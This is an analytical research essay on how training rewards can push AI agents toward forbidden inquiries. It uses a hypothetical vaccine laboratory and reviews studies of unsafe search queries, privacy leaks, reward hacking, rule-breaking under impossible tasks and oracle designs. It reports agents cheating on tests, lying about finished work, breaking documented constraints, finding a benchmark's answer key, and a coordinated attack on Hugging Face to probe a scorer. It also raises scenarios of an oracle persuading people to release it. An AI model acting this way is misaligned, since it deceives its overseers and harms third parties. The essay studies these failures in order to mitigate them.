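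Most of the improvement came from scoring the final answers for safety. With that and the helpfulness points, but without the query reward, the rate fell from 36.3 to 5.8 per cent. A variant with neither the query reward nor the helpfulness points also reached 0.2 per cent, but it did so by searching on only 1.4 per cent of the harmful requests and giving replies of little use. The query reward seems to matter most when developers want the agent to keep searching and offer something useful, such as a safe alternative.

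The figure of 0.2 per cent is probably too low, because the same judge was used to reward the agent in training and to score it in the test. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, the figure was 5.9 per cent. When Shen and colleagues repeated the remedy, harmful outputs were 17.9 per cent for Qwen and 19.8 per cent for Llama, and the Llama figure was worse than that of the untrained Llama agent. They were comparing the remedy with their own method and may not have tuned it as carefully, but the gap is large enough to leave the strength of the remedy in doubt. The remedy also made the agent refuse more harmless requests that merely look dangerous, 12.1 per cent against 1.0 per cent after answer-only training.

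For a laboratory with a question about vaccines, the main limitation is that Zhan and colleagues applied the query reward only to harmful requests. Queries on ordinary questions remained unscored. An agent trained this way may avoid an unsafe query while researching an innocent question, but only because it has generalised from the harmful requests. The laboratory could extend the reward to every query, but it would have to run a judge over all of them. Scoring every query would be a partial form of process-based training, in which an overseer's approval of each step counts towards the reward.

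Blocking unsafe queries from outside the agent is simpler but reduces harmful outputs much less. When Zhan and colleagues skipped every search whose query the judge called unsafe, harmful outputs fell only from 36.3 to 31.1 per cent. The agent could still answer from what it had already learned, or use harmless documents in harmful ways. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) reports a similar limit for a retrieval tool that refuses queries to stop agents from answering unanswerable questions. Some models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, declined to answer much more often when the tool explained its refusal. An agent trained with Search-R1 answered from memory instead, as did the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

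These results are less discouraging than they look for a ban on carrying out an inquiry. Zhan and colleagues wanted to prevent harmful answers, which blocking a query doesn't do. But if the laboratory blocks a search about the spread of V and the system falls back on information it already has, the ban has at least prevented that search. The ban would still fail if the system could calculate the same finding or reword the query until it passed the filter.

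### Searching before refusing

Refusals can survive answer-only training even when the queries get worse. For *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Is Unsafe*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models on ordinary questions and tested them on 299 harmful requests. A judge model scored how firmly each response refused, and how safe the response and each query were, with scores converted to a scale of 0 to 100. Under ordinary prompts, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 91.8 for refusal before training and 92.5 after. It often turned a harmful request into a harmless search, such as one for the legal consequences of a crime instead of the method.

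This good behaviour depended on the model having a chance to refuse before it searched. When the researchers made the trained model start its reply with a search, the safety score of its queries fell 68.6 per cent, from 72.3 to 22.7, and that of its answers fell from 89.5 to 65.4. The model now tended to repeat the harmful request in its first query and often asked for more detail in later ones. The Llama model's query safety score fell from 41.3 to 12.6.

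It would be a mistake to put the whole drop down to the reward, because it compares a trained model with itself under two kinds of prompt. The untrained Qwen model scores only about 36 or 37 when someone makes it search at once. Most of the fall therefore comes from the forced search, and the training seems to account for something like 7 to 14 points, depending on how the researchers forced it. (The two sets of requests were not identical, so even that range is rough.)

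Yang and colleagues explain the result as a conflict between two kinds of training. Earlier training taught the model to refuse in the opening words of a reply. The later reward taught it to write queries that get answers, whether or not the queries are harmful. A refusal that comes first shapes the rest of the reply, but if the model searches first, it follows the later training instead. Results from models that had never learned to refuse fit this account. After the same training, their queries scored 10.7 for Qwen and 4.8 for Llama under ordinary prompts, so the reward evidently did not make them cautious.

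Their reward also gave queries slightly more credit than a strict answer reward would. A correct and well-formatted attempt earned 1, but a wrong answer could still earn 0.3 if the retrieved passages contained the right one, against 0.2 if they did not. Some of the effect might be due to this extra 0.1 for useful searching.

In a later revision, the researchers looked for the change inside the models. A model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called hidden states. The difference between the average hidden states for harmful and benign queries gave the researchers a line along which they could place any query. After 200 steps of GRPO training, the queries the models wrote when forced to search lay about 2.5 times further towards the harmful end than those of the untrained models. Accuracy on ordinary questions improved over the same period.

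An intervention suggests that this correlation is not just a by-product. Pushing the untrained Qwen model's hidden states towards the safe end raised the safety score of its queries from 36.1 to 64.5, often by turning a request for methods into one about legal consequences. The line that worked best for Qwen was almost unrelated to the one that governs refusal. If that holds more widely, teaching a system to refuse bad requests may do little to make its searches safer.

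The remedy uses this measurement during training. A frozen copy of the original model processes each query, and the program measures how far the query lies towards the harmful end. The new reward is the answer reward minus 16 times that distance, with no bonus for queries on the safe side. Training used only ordinary questions, but roughly one query in ten fell slightly on the harmful side, by about 0.04 on average. That lowers the reward by around 0.6, a large penalty when a right answer earns 1.

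After this training, Qwen's queries scored 39.7 under a forced search, compared with 37.0 for the untrained model, and accuracy on ordinary questions barely fell. So the penalty undid the damage from the answer reward but left the model only slightly safer than the untrained one. A penalty along a random line had no such effect. Unlike Zhan and colleagues' query reward, this penalty applies to queries that serve permitted questions, which is what the laboratory would need. But it measures harmfulness in general, and a search about how V spreads might score as harmless.

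Forced search also lowered the query scores of larger models. With GRPO and web search, the score fell from 22.8 to 8.8 for a trained Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and from 51.0 to 31.5 for one with 32 billion. These comparisons again test the same trained model with and without forced search, so they do not show how much the answer reward contributed. It is also unclear whether GRPO or PPO is riskier. Yang and colleagues found GRPO worse, contrary to the results of Zhan and colleagues, but the two groups measured different things.

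### A permitted question with unwanted queries

Both sets of tests used requests that were themselves harmful, unlike the laboratory's. The tests also offered no reward, so a harmful query could not earn the agent anything. Training did reward answers, but no rule excluded any query. The experiments measure how habits from rewarded questions carry over to harmful requests. This is relevant to the laboratory's problem, but it provides little evidence about whether a system would break a known rule to improve its answer. Work on scientific agents has a similar gap. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares such agents with the models they are built on, again using openly harmful requests, and finds that safety declined both in agents that had become better at science questions and in agents that had become worse.

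*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent's web queries reveal private information. It contains 1,001 research tasks, most of which require the agent to combine a company's private documents with public web pages. The answer to one part of a task supplies a detail for the next. For example, an agent might learn from a private file that a shop's online traffic grew by 15 per cent, and then need that figure to find a web page. An outsider who sees only the web queries tries to work out the company's secrets. The tasks are legitimate, and an agent can solve them without leaking anything, but including private details in a query is an easy way to find the right page.

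Before training, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters completed 48.7 per cent of the tasks and leaked private information in 34.0 per cent. Training for task performance alone raised success to 59.3 per cent and leakage to 51.8 per cent. The trained agent sent 7.4 web queries per task, up from 3.8, which gave the outsider more information. Measured leakage was higher at every stage when Claude Opus 4.7 was the judge, but the pattern was the same.

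Gurung and colleagues then added a penalty for queries that a trained classifier flagged as revealing, alone or together with earlier ones. Success was 58.1 per cent and leakage fell to 6.5 per cent. The agent still searched more than the untrained model, but it named the company in 16.8 per cent of its queries instead of 42.9 per cent. Telling the untrained model about the risk lowered leakage only to 25.5 per cent, mainly by making the model search less.

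This case only partly matches the vaccine case. The agent was allowed to know the private facts, and its only error was revealing them, so the relevant ban is on disclosure. Training had been unstable when only the final answer was rewarded, and the researchers instead rewarded useful intermediate steps, such as finding the right document. The agent had no instruction to avoid leaks during the training that increased them, so it was not defying a rule. The models also had at most 7 billion parameters.

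The agent that leaked freely succeeded only 1.2 percentage points more often than the one that had learned not to, which suggests that revealing queries helped very little compared with permitted ones. Yet task-only training made revealing queries much more common. An answer reward may therefore favour an unwanted kind of query even when a permitted kind would work almost as well, if the unwanted kind is easier to find and is not penalised.

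## How the difficulty of the question changes the pressure

The agents in MosaicLeaks could complete nearly as many tasks without revealing anything, so they gave up little by avoiding the unwanted queries. On a harder question, permitted work might not produce an answer, and a forbidden inquiry that would otherwise hardly have mattered could become the only way to earn a reward. But some kinds of difficulty create no pressure to pursue forbidden subquestions.

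### Four kinds of difficulty

The vaccine question might be hard because data are missing. Perhaps nobody has collected samples of V from the regions where new strains tend to appear. The system could rely on older samples, or it could investigate which changes help V spread and infer which strains are probably circulating. The second option is the forbidden inquiry. It would substitute for the missing samples, so collecting them would make the inquiry less valuable.

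The question might also need too much computation for the time available, even though the laboratory has all the samples. A forbidden inquiry is then useful as a shortcut, and more time or a faster computer reduces the pressure.

There may also be no permitted route. Suppose nobody could tell which design will work without knowing which changes help V spread, however much data and time they had. Then extra resources for permitted work make no difference, and the pressure is the whole gap between how well guessing does and how well the forbidden inquiry can do.

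Lastly, the question might have no answer. If the laboratory asks which design protects against every future strain, and none does, no discovery about V can make any design the correct answer. Investigating the spread of V is then worth nothing if the marker rewards only correct answers. But if the marker also accepts wrong answers that look convincing, the system can still earn a reward, and the marker may be the most useful thing to investigate.

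Difficulty affects the pressure only by changing the gap between the success rates of the permitted and forbidden routes. If permitted work answers a hard question 40 per cent of the time and the forbidden inquiry raises that to 42 per cent, the pressure is 0.02. An easier question with rates of 90 and 95 per cent has a pressure of 0.05.

### Keeping only the successes

Suppose developers collect 10,000 attempts at a question, throw away those that fail and train the system to imitate the rest. At the start, 100 of the 10,000 attempts include a forbidden inquiry and the other 9,900 stay within the rules.

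On an easy question, attempts with the inquiry succeed 95 per cent of the time and permitted attempts 90 per cent. The developers keep 95 attempts with the inquiry and 8,910 permitted ones, so the inquiry's share rises only from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. On a hard question, the success rates might be 50 per cent with the inquiry and 1 per cent without it. The developers then keep 50 attempts with the inquiry and 99 without, and its share rises from 1 per cent to about 34 per cent. If the retrained system makes attempts in those proportions and the developers select again, the share reaches about 96 per cent.

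The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, the ratio of forbidden attempts to permitted ones:

*new odds = old odds × (success rate of the forbidden route ÷ success rate of the permitted route)*

The table applies the rule to four invented questions, each starting from a share of 1 per cent.

| Question | Success by the permitted route | Success with the forbidden inquiry | Pressure | Share after one round | Share after two rounds |
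|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 0.05 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Hard, with comparable routes | 40% | 42% | 0.02 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Hard, with almost no permitted route | 1% | 50% | 0.49 | 34% | 96% |
| Nearly hopeless by either route | 0.02% | 1% | 0.01 | 34% | 96% |

The pressure is lower for the nearly hopeless question than for the easy one, yet selection favours the forbidden inquiry as strongly as when the pressure is 0.49. This is because pressure is the difference between success rates, whereas this kind of selection depends on their ratio. A system that planned ahead would expect to gain little from breaking the ban, but forbidden attempts could still come to dominate training because hardly any others succeed. The effect needs many attempts, because only about three in 10,000 succeed on the nearly hopeless question. Developers who make eight attempts will almost always see eight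 failures and have nothing to select.

### Staying close to the starting system

Developers often add a penalty that stops reinforcement learning from changing a model too much. The penalty grows as the model's policy, meaning its probabilities for what it will do, moves away from the policy it started with. The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), showed that the best policy under such a penalty is a reweighted version of the starting one. If β is the strength of the penalty, as in *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), then

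*new probability of an attempt ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/β)*

where ∝ means "is proportional to". *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for an agent's whole course through a task.

If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, a very weak penalty gives nearly the same result as keeping only the successes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a strong penalty changes the starting policy only modestly. For the hard question, where forbidden attempts succeed 50 per cent of the time and other attempts 1 per cent, a β of 0.1 raises the share of forbidden attempts from 1 to about 33 per cent, while a β of 1 raises it only to 1.8 per cent.

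Because the strong penalty applies to permitted improvements as well as forbidden ones, it keeps forbidden inquiries rare on this question mainly by keeping the system bad at the task. The system starts out answering correctly about 1.5 per cent of the time. This rises to about 4 per cent with a β of 1, and to more than 99 per cent with a β of 0.1.

Those figures assume that the system can learn to repeat its successful attempts. If success depends on luck, such as whether an experiment works, training can change only how often the system takes each route. The odds of it taking the forbidden route then grow by a factor of e^(pressure/β). With a pressure of 0.49 and a β of 0.1, the share of attempts that use it rises from 1 to about 58 per cent. Real training may stop well before it reaches the best policy, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that an explicit penalty often makes little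 difference compared with stopping early.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2016, limits optimisation differently. It starts from a base distribution, such as the attempts a trusted researcher might make, and ranks the attempts by expected outcome. It then picks at random from the top fraction, q, instead of taking the best one. If q is 0.1, it picks from the best tenth.

Restricting the choice to the top tenth makes any attempt at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. More generally, the increase is at most a factor of 1/q. It follows that, for any cost that is never negative,

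*expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution*

The scheme's attraction is that this holds even for costs nobody has thought of. To apply it to the ban, we can assign a cost of 1 to an attempt that includes a forbidden inquiry and 0 to one that doesn't. The expected cost is then the probability of breaking the ban. If 1 per cent of the trusted attempts include the inquiry and q is 0.1, that probability is at most 10 per cent.

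Now suppose that only one attempt in a million answers the question. A quantilizer that reliably answers it needs a q of about one in a million, so the bound on the probability of a forbidden inquiry becomes a million times 1 per cent, or 10,000. Since no probability exceeds 1, this bound rules nothing out. It becomes informative again only if fewer than one trusted attempt in a million includes a forbidden inquiry. To guarantee a probability of at most 1 per cent, no more than one trusted attempt in a hundred million could include one.

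The system may still obey the ban when the bound is empty. If forbidden attempts succeed no more often than permitted ones, selecting for success does not raise their share above 1 per cent, however hard the question is. But to rely on this, the laboratory would have to know how the two success rates compare, and the bound was meant to make that unnecessary.

### Cheating on harder tasks

Most measurements that vary difficulty are of reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a shortcut the developers did not intend, such as editing the tests that grade a program. Reward hacking differs from a forbidden inquiry because it can earn the reward without finding the answer, whereas an inquiry into the spread of V would help the system find the right one. But reward hacking also competes with an honest method that works less well as the task gets harder, so the selection argument applies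 to it too.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) comes close to isolating the effect of difficulty. Each step has a standard and a hard version with the same shortcuts available, but the hard version takes more work to complete honestly, for example because it has larger data, decoys, and tighter limits on time and memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard versions but cheated on 1.8 and 1.2 per cent of the hard ones, respectively. These rates are still low, so difficulty alone did not make the two models cheat often. Cheating increased more in models that already cheated on the standard versions.

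*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on three games at five levels of difficulty. One game was Wordle, in which players guess a hidden word, and the researchers made it harder by allowing fewer guesses. They also left a hidden solution and a bug for models to exploit. Cheating rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games, although each combination had only ten runs.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in a setting that rewarded cheating and then tested them on two sets of programming problems. In contrast to the results above, all of the models cheated less on the harder set. The paper's explanation is that cheating was also harder to carry out on that set. If so, this is the case in which solving the problems and cheating both become harder.

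*AgentLTL* (2026) measured whether agents followed procedural rules at five levels of difficulty. Obedience typically varied by less than 5 percentage points across the levels. Accuracy varied more, and one model's fell from 38.9 to 25.0 per cent. Perhaps breaking the rules did not help with the harder tasks, so the difficulty added no pressure to break them. The obedience figure is also a rate per action, and hard tasks often take more actions. An agent that breaks a rule in 1 per cent of its actions will break at least one in about 10 per cent of ten-action tasks and about 40 per cent of fifty-action tasks.

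*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that models began to cheat later in training when researchers gave them easier problems, possibly because correct attempts earned reward more often. The models could already solve 49 per cent of the problems in the easiest set before training. Doubling the length of training on that set hardly changed the amount of cheating, so the easier problems probably did more than briefly delay it.

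*SimHack* (2026) found that training on easy problems first and hard ones later led to earlier cheating than many other orders did. It suggests that the hard problems pile up late in training, when few honest attempts compete with cheats the model has already discovered. More attempts per problem also made cheating start earlier, presumably because a rare cheat is more likely to turn up at least once. For the vaccine system, the result on ordering would favour mixing in easier questions throughout training instead of saving the hard ones for the end.

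### Tasks that cannot be done within the rules

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made programming tasks impossible to pass honestly by changing the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, an altered test might require a function to return 3 where the instructions imply 2. The models were told to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if the tests were faulty. A model could therefore pass only by cheating, so its pass rate measures how often it cheated.

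When one expected value in the tests was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of bugs in real software, but on only 2.9 per cent of those from LiveCodeBench, a collection of smaller self-contained problems. When the SWE-bench tests contradicted each other, it cheated on 54 per cent. None of these tasks had a permitted way to pass, so the gap between the permitted and forbidden routes cannot by itself explain why the rates differ so much. The models also had more tools on the SWE-bench tasks, which probably made it easier to cheat and harder to see that a test was wrong.

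Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating. On contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under loose instructions and 1 per cent under strict ones that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. For o3, another OpenAI model, the rate fell from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. Repeated failure made cheating somewhat more common. When models could submit up to ten times and see which tests had failed, average cheating on contradictory SWE-bench tasks rose from 33 to 38 per cent, while honest performance on the original tasks rose from 80 to 83 per cent.

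These models faced an explicit rule, but passing the altered tests required something wrong, so breaking the rule could not lead to a true answer. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied a case more like the laboratory's ban, in which agents could finish their operations tasks only by breaking a documented constraint. Across four models, making agents more persistent in completing the task raised the violation rate from 29.2 to 58.3 per cent. The rate stayed high when the user was silent, agreed with everything or said that they trusted the agent. It fell back to roughly its original level only when the user asked for the basis of each action before allowing the next.

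The same task can produce very different behaviour depending on how the developers have trained the agent and who is watching. A laboratory will probably value persistence in a system that works on hard questions, but persistence made Lee and colleagues' agents break constraints more often.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, found a similar pattern among agents that AI companies use internally. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. This is roughly what one would expect if the agents misbehaved only for the sake of the task at hand.

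METR also counted cheating among apparently successful runs, and the share appears to be at least 16 per cent for tasks that take people more than eight hours. Like the shares in the selection calculation, this is a share of successes, which can be much higher than the share of attempts. Suppose that 4 attempts in 100 cheat and all of them appear to succeed, while 21 of the other 96 succeed honestly. Cheating then accounts for 4 of the 25 apparent successes, or 16 per cent, but only 4 per cent of attempts. Training on those 25 runs would make cheating more common.

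The podcaster Wiblin (2026), discussing METR's findings, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at one programming task once METR had made it hard enough. He also describes a run in which the same model was told to use a particular AI model through an account, but the account had no credit. It noted that the scorer tested only the outputs, searched online for a free model, and used that instead. This closely resembles the laboratory's worry, because the prescribed method was unavailable and the score did not depend on using it.

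METR produced its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) in cooperation with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which could withdraw silently or redact information. METR also held back some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. These arrangements seem more likely to hide bad behaviour than to exaggerate it. But METR chose some of its tasks because they were hard, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary work.

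### A question about the question

BrowseComp is a test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on it with several agents working together. On two questions, after hundreds of failed searches, the model began reasoning about why the question was so oddly specific. It inferred that the question might come from a test, went through known tests until it identified BrowseComp, and recovered the answers from public files. It checked one answer with an ordinary search and submitted the other directly.

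In 16 further cases the model tried the same approach and failed. On four questions, it abandoned its original search to look for the test and never gave a usable answer. An instrumental inquiry can therefore prevent the system from earning its reward as well as help it do so.

After failing for a long time, the model turned to an instrumental subquestion that nobody had in mind, "Which test is this question from?" This subquestion was not forbidden, since Anthropic had put no restrictions on the search, and Anthropic does not class the behaviour as a security problem. The case is good evidence that a fixed question does not limit where a system looks, but it leaves open whether the model would have broken a rule to look there.

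Reports in March 2026 also made the case sound more dramatic than it was. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, was among those that said the model had decrypted the answers. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock* objects that the password was in the same public file as the scrambled answers, and that published code showed how to use it. In its view, the more interesting part is that the model found another copy of the file when it could not read the original. The criticism seems fair and makes the episode more ordinary, but the episode is still relevant because when an unintended route is easy, a model doesn't have to fail as much on other routes before the unintended one becomes its best option.

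In a revised account of the model's tests, Anthropic flagged 11 unintended solutions among the multi-agent runs, a broader group than the two cases above. When it blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, the model still answered 8 of the 11 correctly. So most of these questions could be answered legitimately, at least on another try. A system that has failed for a long time may also be able to answer by permitted means, but it cannot easily tell whether those means will fail or just take longer.

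### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. The instructions said that any other approach would fail. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, although nobody had intended this.

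METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what three outside investigators found during six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Many, usually those with impossible tasks, began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 shared ideas on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

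The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Those on the board already knew how to produce the expected result without doing the task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined at the peak, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other runs. Understanding or reaching the scorer appeared to be the primary motive for about 60 per cent.

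One would expect this from a task with no answer. Studying the target program could not earn these agents a reward, so they had more reason to investigate the scorer. They were also wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI had not implemented the check they feared. Pressure depends on the actual reward, but an agent that plans acts on the reward it expects. These agents thought their route affected their score, so they looked for ways to make it appear legitimate.

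The agents often recognised that attacking another company was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It cited its peers' behaviour as well as the difficulty of the task. Of the 100 agents, 21 expressed a wish to help the others and 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour. If the agents had remained isolated, an impossible task might have led to many futile attempts at cheating but no attack.

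The investigation has limits that affect this reading. AI agents did most of the analysis of over a thousand very long transcripts, and the investigators did not have time to inspect the classification of motives in detail. They examined agents that had used the message board, so their figures don't compare agents given possible tasks with agents given impossible ones. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and they could not run the main model themselves. That model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. It was a research model, not intended for release, that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, so the incident may be weaker evidence about typical systems.

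### What could narrow the gap

More capable systems should be better at finding permitted routes. If a better model raises the success rate of permitted attempts on the hard question from 1 to 45 per cent, and the success rate of forbidden attempts stays at 50 per cent, one round of selection raises the share of forbidden attempts only from 1 to 1.1 per cent. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of cheating on programming problems, found that the more capable of Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less. Newer Claude models also cheated less than an older one in Zhong and colleagues' experiments.

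But *EvilGenie* cannot rule out that cheating has just moved to harder tasks. Developers tend to give better systems harder questions, and a more capable system may also find forbidden routes that its predecessor would have missed. Among the models Zhong and colleagues tested on SWE-bench, the more capable ones generally cheated more. Wiblin reports that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 and 10 per cent for the two models before it.

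A system may also refuse. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another avoided deleting or restarting the company's machines but kept using its stolen credentials. In a further case, an agent considered using email credentials from a hacked system to ask a dataset's owner politely for access, but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as probable social engineering. Such restraint was rare. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined the attack, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a human. A few considered doing so, but some of those saw no way to do it.

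That suggests making it worthwhile to say "I cannot answer this within the rules". Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and a report of failure some credit c in between, and that the system can tell whether it has found the answer. With s_F and s_P for the success rates of the forbidden and permitted routes,

*pressure = (s_F − s_P) × (1 − c)*

For the hard question with rates of 50 and 1 per cent, a credit of 0.3 for failure lowers the pressure from 0.49 to 0.34. Removing the pressure completely would require rewarding failure as much as a right answer, which would leave the system no incentive to look for the right answer.

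The credit has a much larger effect on selection. With the credit, the average score is 0.65 with the forbidden inquiry and 0.307 without it, so the ratio falls from 50 to about 2.1. If developers keep attempts in proportion to their scores, one round raises the share of forbidden attempts from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, rather than to 34 per cent. Permitted attempts that fail honestly now survive selection, whereas nearly all of them disappeared before.

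The closest experimental evidence comes from Zhong and colleagues, who gave models a way to flag a faulty task for human attention and stop. On contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this lowered cheating from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for o3, with relatively little loss of performance on the original tasks. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. The models earned nothing for stopping, so the experiment tests the effect of being able to report failure, not of being rewarded for it. Still, much of the cheating seems to have happened because the models had no accepted way to give up.

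Credit for failure also rewards giving up early. A system that cannot tell whether its answer is right will do better to report failure whenever its chance of being right is below c. With a credit of 0.3, it would abandon a question that it had a 25% chance of answering correctly. The laboratory could require evidence of serious work before giving the credit, but it may not be able to judge that evidence on a hard question.

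The system must also recognise when it is stuck. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) gave agents tasks they lacked the tools to complete, and found that they often carried on anyway. Agents may find it harder to notice the problem when a task involves a long chain of dependent steps, as answering a research question usually does.

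## What oracle designs restrict and what they leave open

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face could run programs and reach computers outside their test. A developer might instead build an oracle. *Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), describes an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, and finds that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong.

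Oracle designers mostly worry about how an answer could affect its readers. The laboratory in the vaccine case worries instead about what the system investigates before it answers. An oracle design might make a forbidden inquiry less rewarding, or it might only limit what the system can do with the result.

### Settling the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an unproved conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. In a scenario Bostrom has used, an AI system asked to settle it turns the solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone in the process. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says the idea may have come, in slightly different words, from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

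Even a fixed question, such as a request for a mathematical proof, can lead to instrumental subquestions. Looking for a proof takes computation, so one subquestion is "How could I get more computing power?" A system that can act on the answer may earn more reward by doing so. A finished proof might still contain a mistake, so if checking carries no penalty, another check always has some value.

An oracle can't seize hardware, though it might persuade someone to provide it. This restriction addresses most of the scenario, but not inquiries that need only the hardware the system already has. If mathematicians forbade the system to study some dangerous mathematics that would help with the proof, studying it would be as useful to an oracle as to any other system.

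### The counterfactual oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible outputs would persuade people to release it, which would earn it the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an ordinary reward-maximising oracle gives that output whatever the question.

Their counterfactual oracle avoids this by rewarding only the answers that nobody reads. In the vaccine case, it would work as follows:

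1. The laboratory asks about a measurable quantity, F, such as the percentage of people whom design 1 will protect next winter.
2. The oracle answers with a number, o.
3. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits until F is known and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the laboratory switches it off. Only then does anyone read the answer.

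The reward is *I × S(F, o)*, where I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise, and S is a score such as −(F − o)². The expected value of this score is highest when o is the average value the oracle expects for F. Since only erased answers count, the best answer is the average value F would have if nobody read the answer. Manipulating the reader can't increase the reward, because the reward is zero whenever someone reads the answer.

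Armstrong and O'Rourke's model starts when the oracle chooses its output, so it says nothing about inquiries. But it is easy to add one. If the chance of an erasure doesn't depend on what the oracle investigates, then

*pressure = chance of erasure × (expected score with the forbidden inquiry − expected score by the best permitted route)*

where both scores are for erased answers. Suppose that after all the permitted work, F is equally likely to be 40 or 80. The best answer is 60, which is off by 20 either way and scores −400. If investigating the spread of V would reveal which value is right, the score rises to 0. With one erasure in a hundred, the pressure is 4 instead of 400.

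This reduction doesn't help much, because the reward for every other route shrinks by the same factor and the forbidden inquiry still brings more reward than the alternatives. A fixed penalty for investigating spread would now be larger relative to the reward, but the laboratory could get the same effect with any system by lowering the reward for answers. When an oracle learns only from erased answers, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, rare erasures mainly make training take longer.

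The experiment also shows a limit of the design, because the predictions people read can be wrong. A small neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. If the network correctly predicted that a company would make 6 with no prediction to read, and people then read that prediction, the company made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for erased predictions but not for the ones people read.

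A vaccine forecast could err in the opposite direction. If the laboratory reads a favourable forecast and vaccinates millions of people with design 1, strains that escape design 1 may become more common. The vaccine would then protect fewer people than the oracle predicted.

The laboratory would also have to find out the true value of F after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer has been erased. Here the laboratory would have to give people design 1 without the oracle's advice and wait for the winter. If it put the same question to a second oracle in the meantime, the first oracle might have anticipated this. The first oracle's answer would then describe a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, which the design was meant to exclude.

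*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so the laboratory would no longer have to hide real answers. But the system would still look for the best prediction of a future in which nobody reads its answer, so anything that improves the prediction would still be useful to it.

Letting a counterfactual oracle choose its own experiments causes a further problem. The technicians have to read its requests even when an erasure will later hide its answer, so a request can affect F in exactly the cases that earn a reward. For example, an expensive study might use up the money for distributing design 1, which would make the design's performance next winter very easy to predict. The oracle would then have a way to carry out a forbidden experiment and a way to influence the world despite the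 erasure.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design limits the answers instead. The designers write a list of answers they believe are safe, and the oracle must choose one. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no".

For the vaccine question, the list could contain the names of four designs. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward for a similar question about company shares. If n is the number of options and r is the rank that the chosen option turns out to have, then

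*reward = (n − r) ÷ (n − 1)*

With four designs, naming the best earns a reward of 1, the second best two thirds, the third one third and the worst nothing. Suppose the oracle's choice has an average rank of 1.9 when it does only permitted work, and 1.3 when it also investigates the spread of V. The pressure is then (1.9 − 1.3) ÷ 3, or 0.2. The short list prevents the oracle from writing a persuasive message, but the oracle still has an incentive to investigate the spread of V before it chooses.

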